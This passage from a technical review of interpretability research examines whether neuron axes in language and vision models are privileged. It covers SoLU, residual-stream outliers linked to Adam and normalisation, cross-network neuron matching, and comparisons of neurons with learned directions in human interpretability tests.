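Softmax exponentiates every entry and divides each result by the total. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature with its own neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it.

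On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. At every size up to 50 billion parameters, these models performed about as well as ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

The LayerNorm also weakened the penalty on spread-out features. It divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so it scales back up a vector that SoLU has shrunk as a whole. This cancels the denominator of the softmax, and the network behaves as if its activation function were x × exp(x). Large entries still increase relative to small ones, but the LayerNorm can restore the size of a feature spread over many neurons whenever no single large entry dominates.

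To measure the effect on interpretability, some of the authors examined 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five model sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 pieces of text that strongly activated it. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

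| Model | Ordinary activation function | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% interpretable | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so the activation function was not responsible for all of the improvement. One annotator, who was less willing than the other two to ignore weak activations, found an increase from about 20% to 60%, while the others found an increase from about 40% to 60%. Elhage and colleagues do not know why the largest model benefited so little. Its neurons may represent more sophisticated ideas that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

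SoLU helped the researchers understand early layers, where they had previously made almost no progress. For example, they found three neurons that responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English.

Other features may have become harder to find. The annotators read the activations before the extra LayerNorm, but the rest of the network receives them after it. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to involve unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The author did this informally and knew which examples were which, but the result fits the idea that features spread across neurons pass through SoLU as small activations, which the LayerNorm then scales back up.

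Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure. A neuron's strongest examples show only whether it has a single meaning when it is very active, and SoLU favours those activations. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore better evidence that an activation function can make a neuron's strongest responses share one meaning than that it gives the neuron only one meaning overall. Performance fell without the LayerNorm and returned with it, as one would expect if the models need superposition, but the researchers call this evidence circumstantial.

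### Outliers in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers reported that some coordinates of the residual stream reached values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage and colleagues investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They first counted coordinates with an absolute value above 6, but wanted a measure that did not depend on a chosen threshold.

They settled on kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If each feature points in a random direction, its coordinates resemble draws from a Gaussian distribution. Adding several such features gives another Gaussian, so the entries of an activation vector should have a kurtosis of about 3, or an excess kurtosis of about zero. The trained model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A high value indicates a privileged basis,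 but a value of 3 does not rule one out, because the features could produce Gaussian activations by chance.

The researchers then tested possible causes. They replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has a single shared gain and so does not depend on the axes. The new model performed equally well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

Another possible cause was numerical precision. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from giving large features their own coordinates. But rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss much less than retraining with a different random seed did.

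Precision could still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream. In the first, every layer used the same rotation, so the layers all computed on one set of axes and communicated on another. In the second, each connection to the stream had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

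The first model still had outliers, as prominent as before, on the axes that its layers used for computation. In the second model, where the layers shared no axes, only small traces remained, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore arise from the axes on which the layers compute, and they become large only when many layers use the same axes. They also seem unnecessary, since the second model performed just as well with almost none.

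### The case against Adam

Elhage and colleagues came to suspect the Adam optimizer by process of elimination. Adam divides the update for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient entry, multiplied by the learning rate.

Suppose plain gradient descent would move two weights in the direction (1, 2), while Adam would move them in the direction (1, 1). On the rotated axes (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), gradient descent would move them along (2, 1), which is the same movement written in the new coordinates. Adam would again move them along (1, 1), but on the original axes this is (0.2, 1.4). The choice of axes therefore changes the direction in which Adam moves the weights, even though it doesn't change the loss.

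Elhage and colleagues did not train a model with another optimizer, and said they could not conclusively attribute the privileged basis to Adam. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which does not favor any basis. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. The SGD model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which explains why few people train language models this way.

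In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, carries out Adam's calculation in the rotated axes and rotates the resulting update back. They combined it with a change to the attention layers. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average kurtosis for all tokens after the first fell from about 352 to 3.0. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the standard version.

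More recent experiments extend the case beyond the residual stream. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares nine optimizers on a matrix recovery task. At four of five problem sizes, every run of gradient descent, Muon and a version of Adam with one shared scale had a lower recovery error than every run of Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor. Unlike the second group, the first group works the same way however the axes are rotated. Two other optimizers, signum and a version of Shampoo, did not fit the pattern. The paper also finds that Adam depends on the axes inside an attention head.

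The shared-scale version of Adam needed about eight times as many steps to fit the data, so the uneven scaling that breaks the symmetry also makes Adam fast. Kaul and colleagues' results suggest that this scaling doesn't have to follow the axes on which the computer stores the weights. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers worse in rotated coordinates.

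### Causes besides the optimizer

Kaul and colleagues' own tests show that Adam cannot be the whole explanation. They trained 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models with different combinations of components. These included the normalisation, which had either a separate gain for each coordinate or a single gain for all of them, and the softmax in the attention layers. The standard softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still attend to something, usually the first token. The modified softmax adds 1 to the denominator, which allows the head to attend to almost nothing.

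| Optimizer | Normalisation gains | Attention softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Separate (LayerNorm) | Modified | 244.7 |
| Adam | Shared | Modified | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | Shared | Modified | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | Shared | Modified | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | Shared | Modified | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | Shared | Modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Shared | Standard | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Separate (RMSNorm) | Modified | 380.9 |
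| OrthoAdam | Separate (LayerNorm) | Modified | 188.4 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers only when the gains were shared and the softmax was modified. Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers appear with Adam even without separate gains. The last two rows suggest that separate gains can produce outliers even without Adam's usual axes. The SGD runs all used shared gains and the modified softmax, and they lasted eight times as long as the others, so they do not show that changing only the optimizer would remove the outliers from a standard model of this size.

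The effect of the softmax is more puzzling, because the softmax acts on attention scores and does not single out any of the stream's coordinates. Kaul and colleagues regard excessive attention to the first token and outliers in the stream as separate phenomena, but their results for a 130-million-parameter Llama 2 model fit poorly with this view. Kurtosis, measured without the first token, was 170.0 with neither change, 169.5 with OrthoAdam alone, 181.2 with the modified softmax alone, and 6.9 with both. The two causes seem to interact, at least in this model.

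He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found that normalisation affects outliers. They used AdamW, a common variant of Adam, to train models with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a normalisation without learned gains. All the models developed outliers, and the version without gains had the highest kurtosis.

They then removed all the normalisation layers. To keep training stable, they scaled down each layer's contribution to the stream and added a mechanism to stop attention from concentrating on single tokens. This greatly reduced the outliers, even though they still used AdamW. A 1.2-billion-parameter version matched the standard model's perplexity of 13.9. Adam's separate scaling of each weight is therefore not enough to produce large outliers in every transformer.

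He and colleagues also found fewer outliers when they changed the optimizer to SOAP or Shampoo, which account for relationships between weights instead of scaling each one separately. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) proves that such methods can be made equivariant, meaning that rotating the problem rotates the solution in the same way.

Engineers care about outliers because storing activations as 8-bit integers saves memory and computation, and outliers make this harder. A few huge values stretch the range the integers must cover, leaving little precision for the rest. When He and colleagues converted a small model of the usual design to 8-bit integers, its perplexity rose from 16.00 to 63.4. With their new block and SOAP, it rose only from 14.71 to 14.87.

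The outliers make only a few coordinates special, which limits their relevance to interpretability. Kaul and colleagues calculate that a vector with one huge coordinate and Gaussian noise everywhere else has a kurtosis that grows in proportion to its number of dimensions. A single coordinate can therefore produce a very high kurtosis even when the remaining thousand or more have no preferred axes. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates represent nothing meaningful, because the same ones are large whatever the input. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features learned by sparse autoencoders do align with the outlier coordinates, but their post gives no details.

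### Specialised units in vision models

In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) looked for special axes using brain scans instead of kurtosis. They recorded the activations of several vision models and used them to predict one person's brain responses to images. They then refitted the prediction using only the coordinates with the largest weights. If a small share of the coordinates predicts the brain responses nearly as well as all of them, the relevant information is concentrated in a few units.

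They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the activations, and again after rotating them onto their principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variance as possible. A linear prediction from all the coordinates should be equally accurate in all three cases, but each coordinate's contribution changes. Their specialisation score is the original axes' advantage over the random axes, divided by the principal components' advantage over the random axes.

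Some vision transformers scored highly at layer outputs that do not pass through an elementwise nonlinearity. In a few cases, the original axes concentrated the information as well as the principal components did. Vision transformers with the same architecture scored higher when trained to match images with text, or trained on unlabelled images, than when trained to classify labelled images.

These results show that neither a nonlinearity at that point nor the architecture alone determines whether units specialise. Robinson and Bonner suggest that optimizers such as Adam may be responsible, but they did not vary the optimizer. The training methods they compared differ in their objectives, so either the objective or the optimizer could be the cause. The score may also partly reflect the outliers known from language models, since a few coordinates with very large variance would resemble the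 leading principal components. Training the same vision transformer once with Adam and once with OrthoAdam, then measuring specialisation with and without the largest coordinates, would help separate these explanations.

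## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same axes

Two networks can share an architecture and training set but start from different random weights. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, each network could learn its own rotation of the same representation, and a neuron in one would usually have no counterpart in the other. If training aligns particular features with individual axes, similar neurons should appear in both networks, though in a different order.

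Researchers can compare the axes of separately trained networks without deciding what any neuron means. If the axes matched, that would be evidence that they are special. They could also differ without being arbitrary, because each network could depend on its own axes, as the rotation experiment by Brown and colleagues suggests. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) summarises an early comparison of image classifiers by Li and colleagues, which found that groups of neurons spanned the same low-dimensional subspaces in different networks, but the individual axes within those subspaces differed.

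### Why common similarity measures cannot settle it

The most widely used measures of similarity between networks are unaffected by rotation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), for example, compares the distances between every pair of inputs in one network with the same distances in the other. In the two-neuron layer, *maisons* and *maison* are 2 units apart both on the neuron axes, at (1, 2) and (−0.6, 0.8), and on the rotated axes, at (2, 1) and (0, 1). RSA would therefore rate the two versions as identical, although none of the neurons match.

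Procrustes distance removes rotation explicitly. If X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, the distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q. Two other popular measures, centred kernel alignment and canonical correlation analysis, also ignore rotation.

*Soft Matching Distance*, by Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams, gives an example of a difference that these measures miss. Many of the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, detect edges. After a random rotation, the filters show almost no sign of edge detection, but all three measures treat the original and rotated sets as equivalent.

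### Matching neurons one to one

A suitable measure has to be sensitive to rotation but not depend on the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. Suppose two networks have three neurons each, and their activations correlate as follows over a set of inputs.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives the highest average correlation, (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.67. A1 and B1 look like the best match, but pairing them leaves A2 with B2 and lowers the average to 0.5. This maximum average is the permutation correlation. Brown and colleagues define it as the maximum, over all orderings p, of Σᵢ Cov(Xᵢ, Yₚ₍ᵢ₎). If every neuron's activation has variance one, dividing by the number of neurons gives the average correlation.

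One-to-one pairing requires networks of equal size. A simple alternative is to pair each neuron with its best match, even if that match is already paired with another neuron. In the table, A1 and A2 would both be paired with B1, and the average would be 0.7. But under this method, a large network scores as similar to almost any other. Khosla and Williams imagine two networks, X and Y, with three neurons each and no correlation between them, and a third network, Z, that contains copies of all six neurons. Every neuron in X and Y has an exact match in Z, so both networks get a perfect score of 1 when compared with Z.

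*Soft Matching Distance* solves this by giving each network a total weight of one, divided equally among its neurons. The matching can split a neuron's weight between several partners, but it must use up all the weight on both sides:

s(X, Y) = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Here Pᵢⱼ is the weight that neuron i in X shares with neuron j in Y. Each row of P sums to 1/Nₓ and each column to 1/Nᵧ, where Nₓ and Nᵧ are the numbers of neurons in X and Y. In the example, each neuron in X has a weight of 1/3 and each neuron in Z has a weight of 1/6. Only half the weight of a neuron in X can go to its copy in Z, and the other half must go to neurons it is uncorrelated with, so the score is 0.5. The soft-matching distance uses the same constraints but minimises the squared distance between matched neurons' activations and takes the square root.

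When two networks have the same number of neurons, the best soft matching is a one-to-one pairing, and the soft-matching score equals the average permutation correlation. So the two research groups used nearly the same measure but reached opposite conclusions about whether networks converge on a basis.

### Different baselines, different answers

Brown and colleagues compared pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers at widths up to 32 times the original and found that the permutation correlation hardly changed with width. This was surprising because earlier results had seemed to suggest that wide networks learn the same neurons in a different order. In that earlier work, researchers reordered one network's neurons to fit the other's and averaged the two sets of weights. When the original networks were wide enough, the merged network's error on CIFAR-10 was less than two percentage points higher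 than theirs.

Brown and colleagues found another explanation, which is that wide networks seem to tolerate noise well and so can merge successfully without having similar axes. Wider networks also merged better when their neurons were not reordered, and averaging a trained network with a random one did less damage when the networks were wider.

Brown and colleagues' evidence against convergence was that untrained pairs of networks matched better than trained pairs at all but the narrowest widths. Khosla and Williams instead used rotated versions of the trained networks as the baseline. They applied a random rotation Q gradually, using fractional powers Q^α, from α = 0 (no rotation) to α = 1 (the full rotation). For ResNet-20 networks with different seeds, the soft-matching score was highest on the neuron axes and fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. It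 also fell when they compared ResNet-20 with VGG16, a different architecture, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100.

Two trained networks can agree on their axes more than chance predicts and still match less well than two untrained ones. This would happen if, for example, the trained networks scored 0.4, the score dropped to 0.2 when we rotated one of them, and the untrained networks scored 0.5.

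Rotation is the better baseline for this question because it changes only the axes, while replacing trained networks with untrained ones also changes what they represent. The neurons of an untrained network are all random draws from the same distribution, so a wide layer in one untrained network may contain a close match for most neurons in another. As Brown and colleagues note, two infinitely wide networks would be the same up to the order of their neurons. Training can make neurons more varied, which gives two networks more ways to differ.

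But a drop after rotation doesn't prove that individual neurons correspond. If most neurons in both networks become more active for high-contrast images, nearly every pair will be positively correlated. A rotation mixes neurons with positive and negative weights, so it would lower the score even if no two neurons shared anything more specific than this response to contrast, and an untrained network might show the same drop.

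The best test therefore combines the two baselines and measures whether the gap between the neuron axes and rotated axes grows during training. de Varda and colleagues did this for the residual streams of Pythia language models, using pairs with different seeds at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They matched units by the absolute size of the correlation, which also removes the problem with signs. Before training, the average gap was 0.003, which was indistinguishable from zero. By the end it was 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.018), and it had grown at every size. Most of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000.

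So training creates some agreement between axes, but very little in the residual stream. Sharing an architecture added little agreement. Two 160-million-parameter Pythia models with different seeds had a correlation of 0.30, compared with an average of 0.27 for the twelve pairs, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for other pairs. Running the same test on Brown and colleagues' classifiers would show whether training also increases agreement there, where untrained pairs already score high.

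### How early layers fix the axes

Brown and colleagues also found that sharing early blocks makes two networks' axes more similar. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the permutation correlation significantly in vision transformers and in ConvNeXt models, a type of convolutional network. They could also attach the later layers of one ConvNeXt model directly to the early layers of another with a smaller loss of accuracy.

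They had suspected that the residual stream carries the early layers' axes through the network. But removing the nonlinearities from that stream in a ResNet-20 barely changed the results, so a linear stream does not seem to be the cause. The experiment shows that a network's later axes depend partly on the axes it receives from earlier layers. Much of the disagreement between independently trained networks may therefore begin with chance differences near the input.

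### A minority of neurons recur

An average over all neurons can hide a small group that matches well. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for such a group among MLP neurons. They ran about 10 million tokens of text through pairs of language models from different families and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match, or "Rosetta Neurons", if each was the other's closest counterpart.

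In models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls by about 60%. Vision models followed a similar pattern. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size.

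This seems to contradict Brown and colleagues' result for untrained networks, but their permutation correlation averages over every neuron, including poor matches, while Dravid and colleagues count only mutual best matches. They also studied transformers instead of convolutional networks. Their rule requires no minimum correlation, so some of their matches could be weak. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* reports that Gurnee and colleagues, using a stricter criterion, found that only 1–5% of neurons recurred across five GPT-2 models.

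Dravid and colleagues explain the shrinking share with a model of superposition. In the model, the importance of the feature ranked r falls as r^(−β), with β greater than 1. The network has a limited capacity for isolating features in single neurons, proportional to its number of neurons N, and isolating a feature more cleanly brings diminishing returns. The optimal allocation of this capacity isolates a number of features proportional to N^(1/β), which grows more slowly than N. The remaining features stay mixed, in combinations that differ from network to network. The observed exponents would require a β between about 1.4 and 2.

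If this is right, the neurons that recur should also be the ones with a single meaning. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports that in all twelve ordered pairs of four vision models, neurons that scored higher on a measure of having one meaning had closer counterparts in the other model. The relationship was weaker in three language models.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them are more likely to resemble each other, and that the constraints of the task can also determine the axes. De Varda and colleagues point out that the argument about single units relies on elementwise nonlinearities, so it does not explain why axes agree in the residual stream. They suggest that a stream coordinate may behave as it does because a few MLP neurons feed into it strongly, but they have not tested this.

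### Axes shared with brains

Neuroscientists also debate whether single neurons' responses matter or only the pattern across a population. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report that axes were consistent between individual people, between artificial networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also found that these axes have practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

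The effect is weaker for language. De Varda and colleagues compared their twelve models with brain scans of people reading sentences. They predicted the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, from the single model unit that matched it best. The average correlation fell from 0.065 on the original axes to 0.054 after a random rotation in one experiment, and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. All twelve models did worse after rotation in both experiments, but even the original axes explained very little of the brain's activity. In vision networks and sensory brain areas, the original axes come much closer to the best possible rotation.

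A voxel contains many neurons, so matching a voxel is not the same as matching a single biological neuron. Recordings from single neurons avoid this problem. *Complete or Sparse* used 3,200 images to compare 58 neurons from one macaque with 110 from another, and found that neurons with clearer meanings again tended to have closer counterparts in the other animal.

Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, took a different approach, called sparse component alignment:

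1. Break the responses of a brain region into 20 components, using a method that allows no negative values and favours sparse ones.
2. For every pair of images, record a 1 if both activate the same component most strongly, and a 0 otherwise.
3. Repeat this 50 times and average the results.
4. Do the same for a network layer, and correlate the two tables.

They applied it to three pathways in the visual cortex. The ventral pathway is associated with recognising objects, the lateral with social scenes and motion, and the dorsal with guiding actions. The correlations for AlexNet depend heavily on the choice of measure.

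| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction of voxels | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse component alignment | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

Linear prediction suggests that a network trained to recognise objects is most similar to the dorsal pathway. Sparse component alignment suggests that it is most similar to the ventral pathway, which is more plausible, and its scores for the other two pathways are close to those of an untrained network. *Soft Matching Distance* also found that object-recognition networks fit the ventral pathway best, which linear prediction did not show.

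However, the components are weighted combinations of voxels or units, so they need not lie along the original axes. When Marvi and colleagues paired brain and network components one to one, they found only modest similarity in all three pathways. The ventral pathway's advantage therefore comes from how the components group images, and is weaker evidence that brains and networks share individual axes.

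### How superposition lowers the scores

Two networks could represent the same features and still match poorly if their neurons combine those features differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated this effect for uncorrelated features with equal variance. If one network gives each feature its own neuron and the other mixes n features equally in each neuron, the best match has a correlation of 1/√n, or about 0.58 for three features. If both networks mix features in pairs, but one groups them as (1, 2), (3, 4) and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5), matched neurons share one of their two features and have a correlation of 0.5.

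They then trained pairs of small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks with different seeds did pack their shared features differently. Almost every neuron's mixture of features correlated below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. When the researchers used SAEs to separate the features and matched those instead of neurons, the score rose sharply for 16 and 32 neurons, to nearly 1 for 32. For 8 neurons it fell, perhaps because the two networks had stored different features.

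The results for full-sized image classifiers were less uniform. Longon and colleagues found that SAE features raised the soft-matching score in both layers they tested of a vision transformer and in a deep layer of a ResNet-50, but lowered it in an intermediate layer of the same network. They suggest that the intermediate layer has simpler features with little superposition, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. SAE features also improved linear predictions of one person's brain responses, by 13.9% for the ResNet-50 and 3.5% for the transformer, with similar results for three other people. But the researchers acknowledge that an SAE might construct new features instead of recovering the network's own.

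Two networks can therefore have a low matching score even when they have learned the same features. De Varda and colleagues' average of 0.27 is what the 1/√n formula gives for about 14 features per unit, but noise or different features could produce the same number. Brown and colleagues' low correlations are still evidence that their classifiers have different neuron axes, but they do not show that the classifiers learned different features, because networks that pack the same features differently also have different axes. Superposition might also explain why trained pairs matched less well than untrained ones, if training leads each network to pack features in its own way, but Brown and colleagues did not test this.

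High scores are ambiguous too, because networks might, as Longon and colleagues point out, converge on similar ways of packing features.

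## Whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions

A neuron that recurs across networks may still have no meaning that a person could describe. To look for a meaning, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and check whether they share a theme. They can test any other direction the same way, by projecting each activation vector onto it and ranking the inputs by the result. If neurons carry meanings that other directions lack, their top-ranked inputs should share a describable theme more often than those of other directions.

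### Random directions and rotated layers

For several years the default view was that neurons are no easier to interpret than other directions. This view came from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers trained a network on handwritten digits, then searched a separate set of images for those that most strongly activated particular neurons, and did the same for random directions. The top images for each neuron looked alike, and so did those for each random direction. The paper describes one neuron as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". AlexNet gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer.

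The researchers made these judgements by eye. They published a few rows of images with their own captions, but no independent ratings and no count of how many directions had a clear theme.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how closely individual units matched labelled concepts. They assembled images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A unit in a convolutional layer responds separately at each position in an image, so its activations form a map. For each unit, they highlighted the 0.5% of positions with the highest activations across the dataset. They compared the highlighted regions with each labelled concept using intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together.

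A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score exceeded 0.04. This standard is lenient, since a unit that highlighted as many pixels as the dataset's lamps occupied would count as a lamp detector if 8% of its highlighted pixels fell on lamps. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

They applied the method to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet that had learned to recognise places. When they multiplied the layer's output by a random rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. As they gradually increased the rotation, the number fell. The rotation doesn't reduce accuracy, because the later layers can undo it. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks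 it tested. For most concepts, the best single unit also matched the concept better than the best direction in a rotated layer.

The two groups reached opposite conclusions largely because Szegedy and colleagues' test is much easier to pass. The neuron that mixes "plural" with "French" would pass it, because the inputs that activate it most would all be French plurals, which look like one clear theme. A random direction can pass for the same reason. The test is even easier with digits, because there are only ten classes and images of the same digit tend to have similar activation vectors. Bau and colleagues fixed their list of concepts in advance and required a match across the whole dataset, so a unit scored lower whenever it responded strongly to something else.

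Their result is therefore the better evidence, and it favours the neurons of that layer over random directions. Part of the drop could come from duplication, since the method counts a concept only once even if many directions in the rotated layer detect it. The method also misses any theme that the labels leave out. Bau and colleagues asked people to check the method's labels for the original units. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of them, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, where the available colours and textures described few units well, the figures were 37% and 82%. As in Brown and colleagues' experiment, beating a random rotation does not show that neurons are the best directions available.

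### An automated score and its check against people

Borowski and colleagues designed a test that needs no list of concepts. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chooses which of two new images also activates it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues extended this test to nine vision models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). For the neurons of a ResNet-50, participants chose correctly in about 83% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many neurons therefore have recognisable themes. But the researchers assumed that features line up with single units, and they acknowledge that their results do not rule out other encodings.

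*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used these human answers to validate an automated score that could also rate directions other than neurons. The score is the average similarity between the five images that activate a direction most. It measures the similarity of two images by comparing the activations they produce in a separate, pretrained image classifier.

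For the check, a simple program did the same task as the human participants, choosing whichever new image was closest to any of the nine strongly activating images. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, it predicted the participants' choices with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse in later layers, so Klindt and colleagues restricted most of their analysis to an early layer with 256 neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on the small CIFAR-10 images.

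Klindt and colleagues found their best directions with k-means, which sorts activation vectors into groups and uses the centre of each group as a direction. With 256 groups, as many as there are neurons in the layer, the directions scored higher than the neurons and higher than directions from several other methods, including ICA and a sparse autoencoder. K-means improved on both neurons that scored well and neurons that scored badly. The researchers again found directions that scored higher than single neurons when they used the same approach on recordings from the visual cortex of macaques.

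In another test, they added the standardised activations of two neurons and compared the sum's interpretability score with that of the more interpretable neuron. Most sums scored lower, but a good fraction scored higher. Adding a second neuron helped least when the first was already easy to interpret. This is consistent with a layer in which some neurons respond to a single theme and other features are spread across several neurons.

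The score may favour k-means because k-means groups images that have similar activations in one image classifier, and the score is higher when images have similar activations in another. The improvement over neurons was largest when Klindt and colleagues measured similarity by average colour, and smaller when they asked whether images had the same class label. They also checked the score only against human answers about neurons, which does not show that it is equally accurate for other directions.

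Klindt and colleagues found that k-means directions also scored higher than neurons in untrained networks, so the advantage in the trained network may come partly from the images and the architecture.

### Neurons and learned directions, judged by people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested learned directions on 481 participants across three experiments that used Borowski's task. The directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions and allows no negative numbers in the directions or weights.

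For each of 80 neurons per network, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most. They learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. One group of participants then saw images selected using the neuron, and another saw images selected using its matched direction.

After the first experiment, the researchers noticed that participants could choose the right image without recognizing what the neuron detects. For example, a neuron that detects fish scales might respond most to fish and least to dogs, so a participant could choose the fish without noticing the scales. In the other two experiments, they therefore drew the contrasting images from the same categories as the strongly activating images, or from related ones.

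| Network | Contrasting images | Correct choices, neurons | Correct choices, learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Participants were more accurate on the learned directions than on neurons each time. In ResNet-50, the gap grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points when the researchers matched the categories, so the shortcut does not seem to explain it, although the researchers believe they removed the shortcut only partly. Accuracy on learned directions also rose with layer depth, while accuracy on neurons showed no reliable trend.

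ResNet-50 scored higher than VGG16 for interpretability when participants judged learned directions, but the two scored about the same for neurons. Colin and colleagues measured how strongly each learned direction concentrated on a few neurons, on a scale from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single neuron. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. They interpret ResNet-50's lower average as a sign that it has more superposition.

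The matching procedure gives the learned directions some advantage. Each one captures the most common pattern among images that a neuron has already selected, so its own top images should be more uniform. Colin and colleagues left directions learned from a full layer to future work and did not include random directions. Together with Network Dissection, their results suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than random directions but harder than directions fitted to the activations. De Varda and colleagues found the same order when they tested how well the axes of language models track linguistic features.

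### When guessing does better than chance

Some of the same researchers later questioned the task. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), they replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which should reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could do this by ruling out the new image that looked more like the weakly activating ones.

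In the earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. The transformer has the larger margin when each score is measured from these new baselines instead of from 50%. The same problem could affect a comparison of neurons with learned directions if one set of contrasting images is easier to rule out. Colin and colleagues' category matching reduces this risk, but a separate baseline for each kind of direction would measure it.

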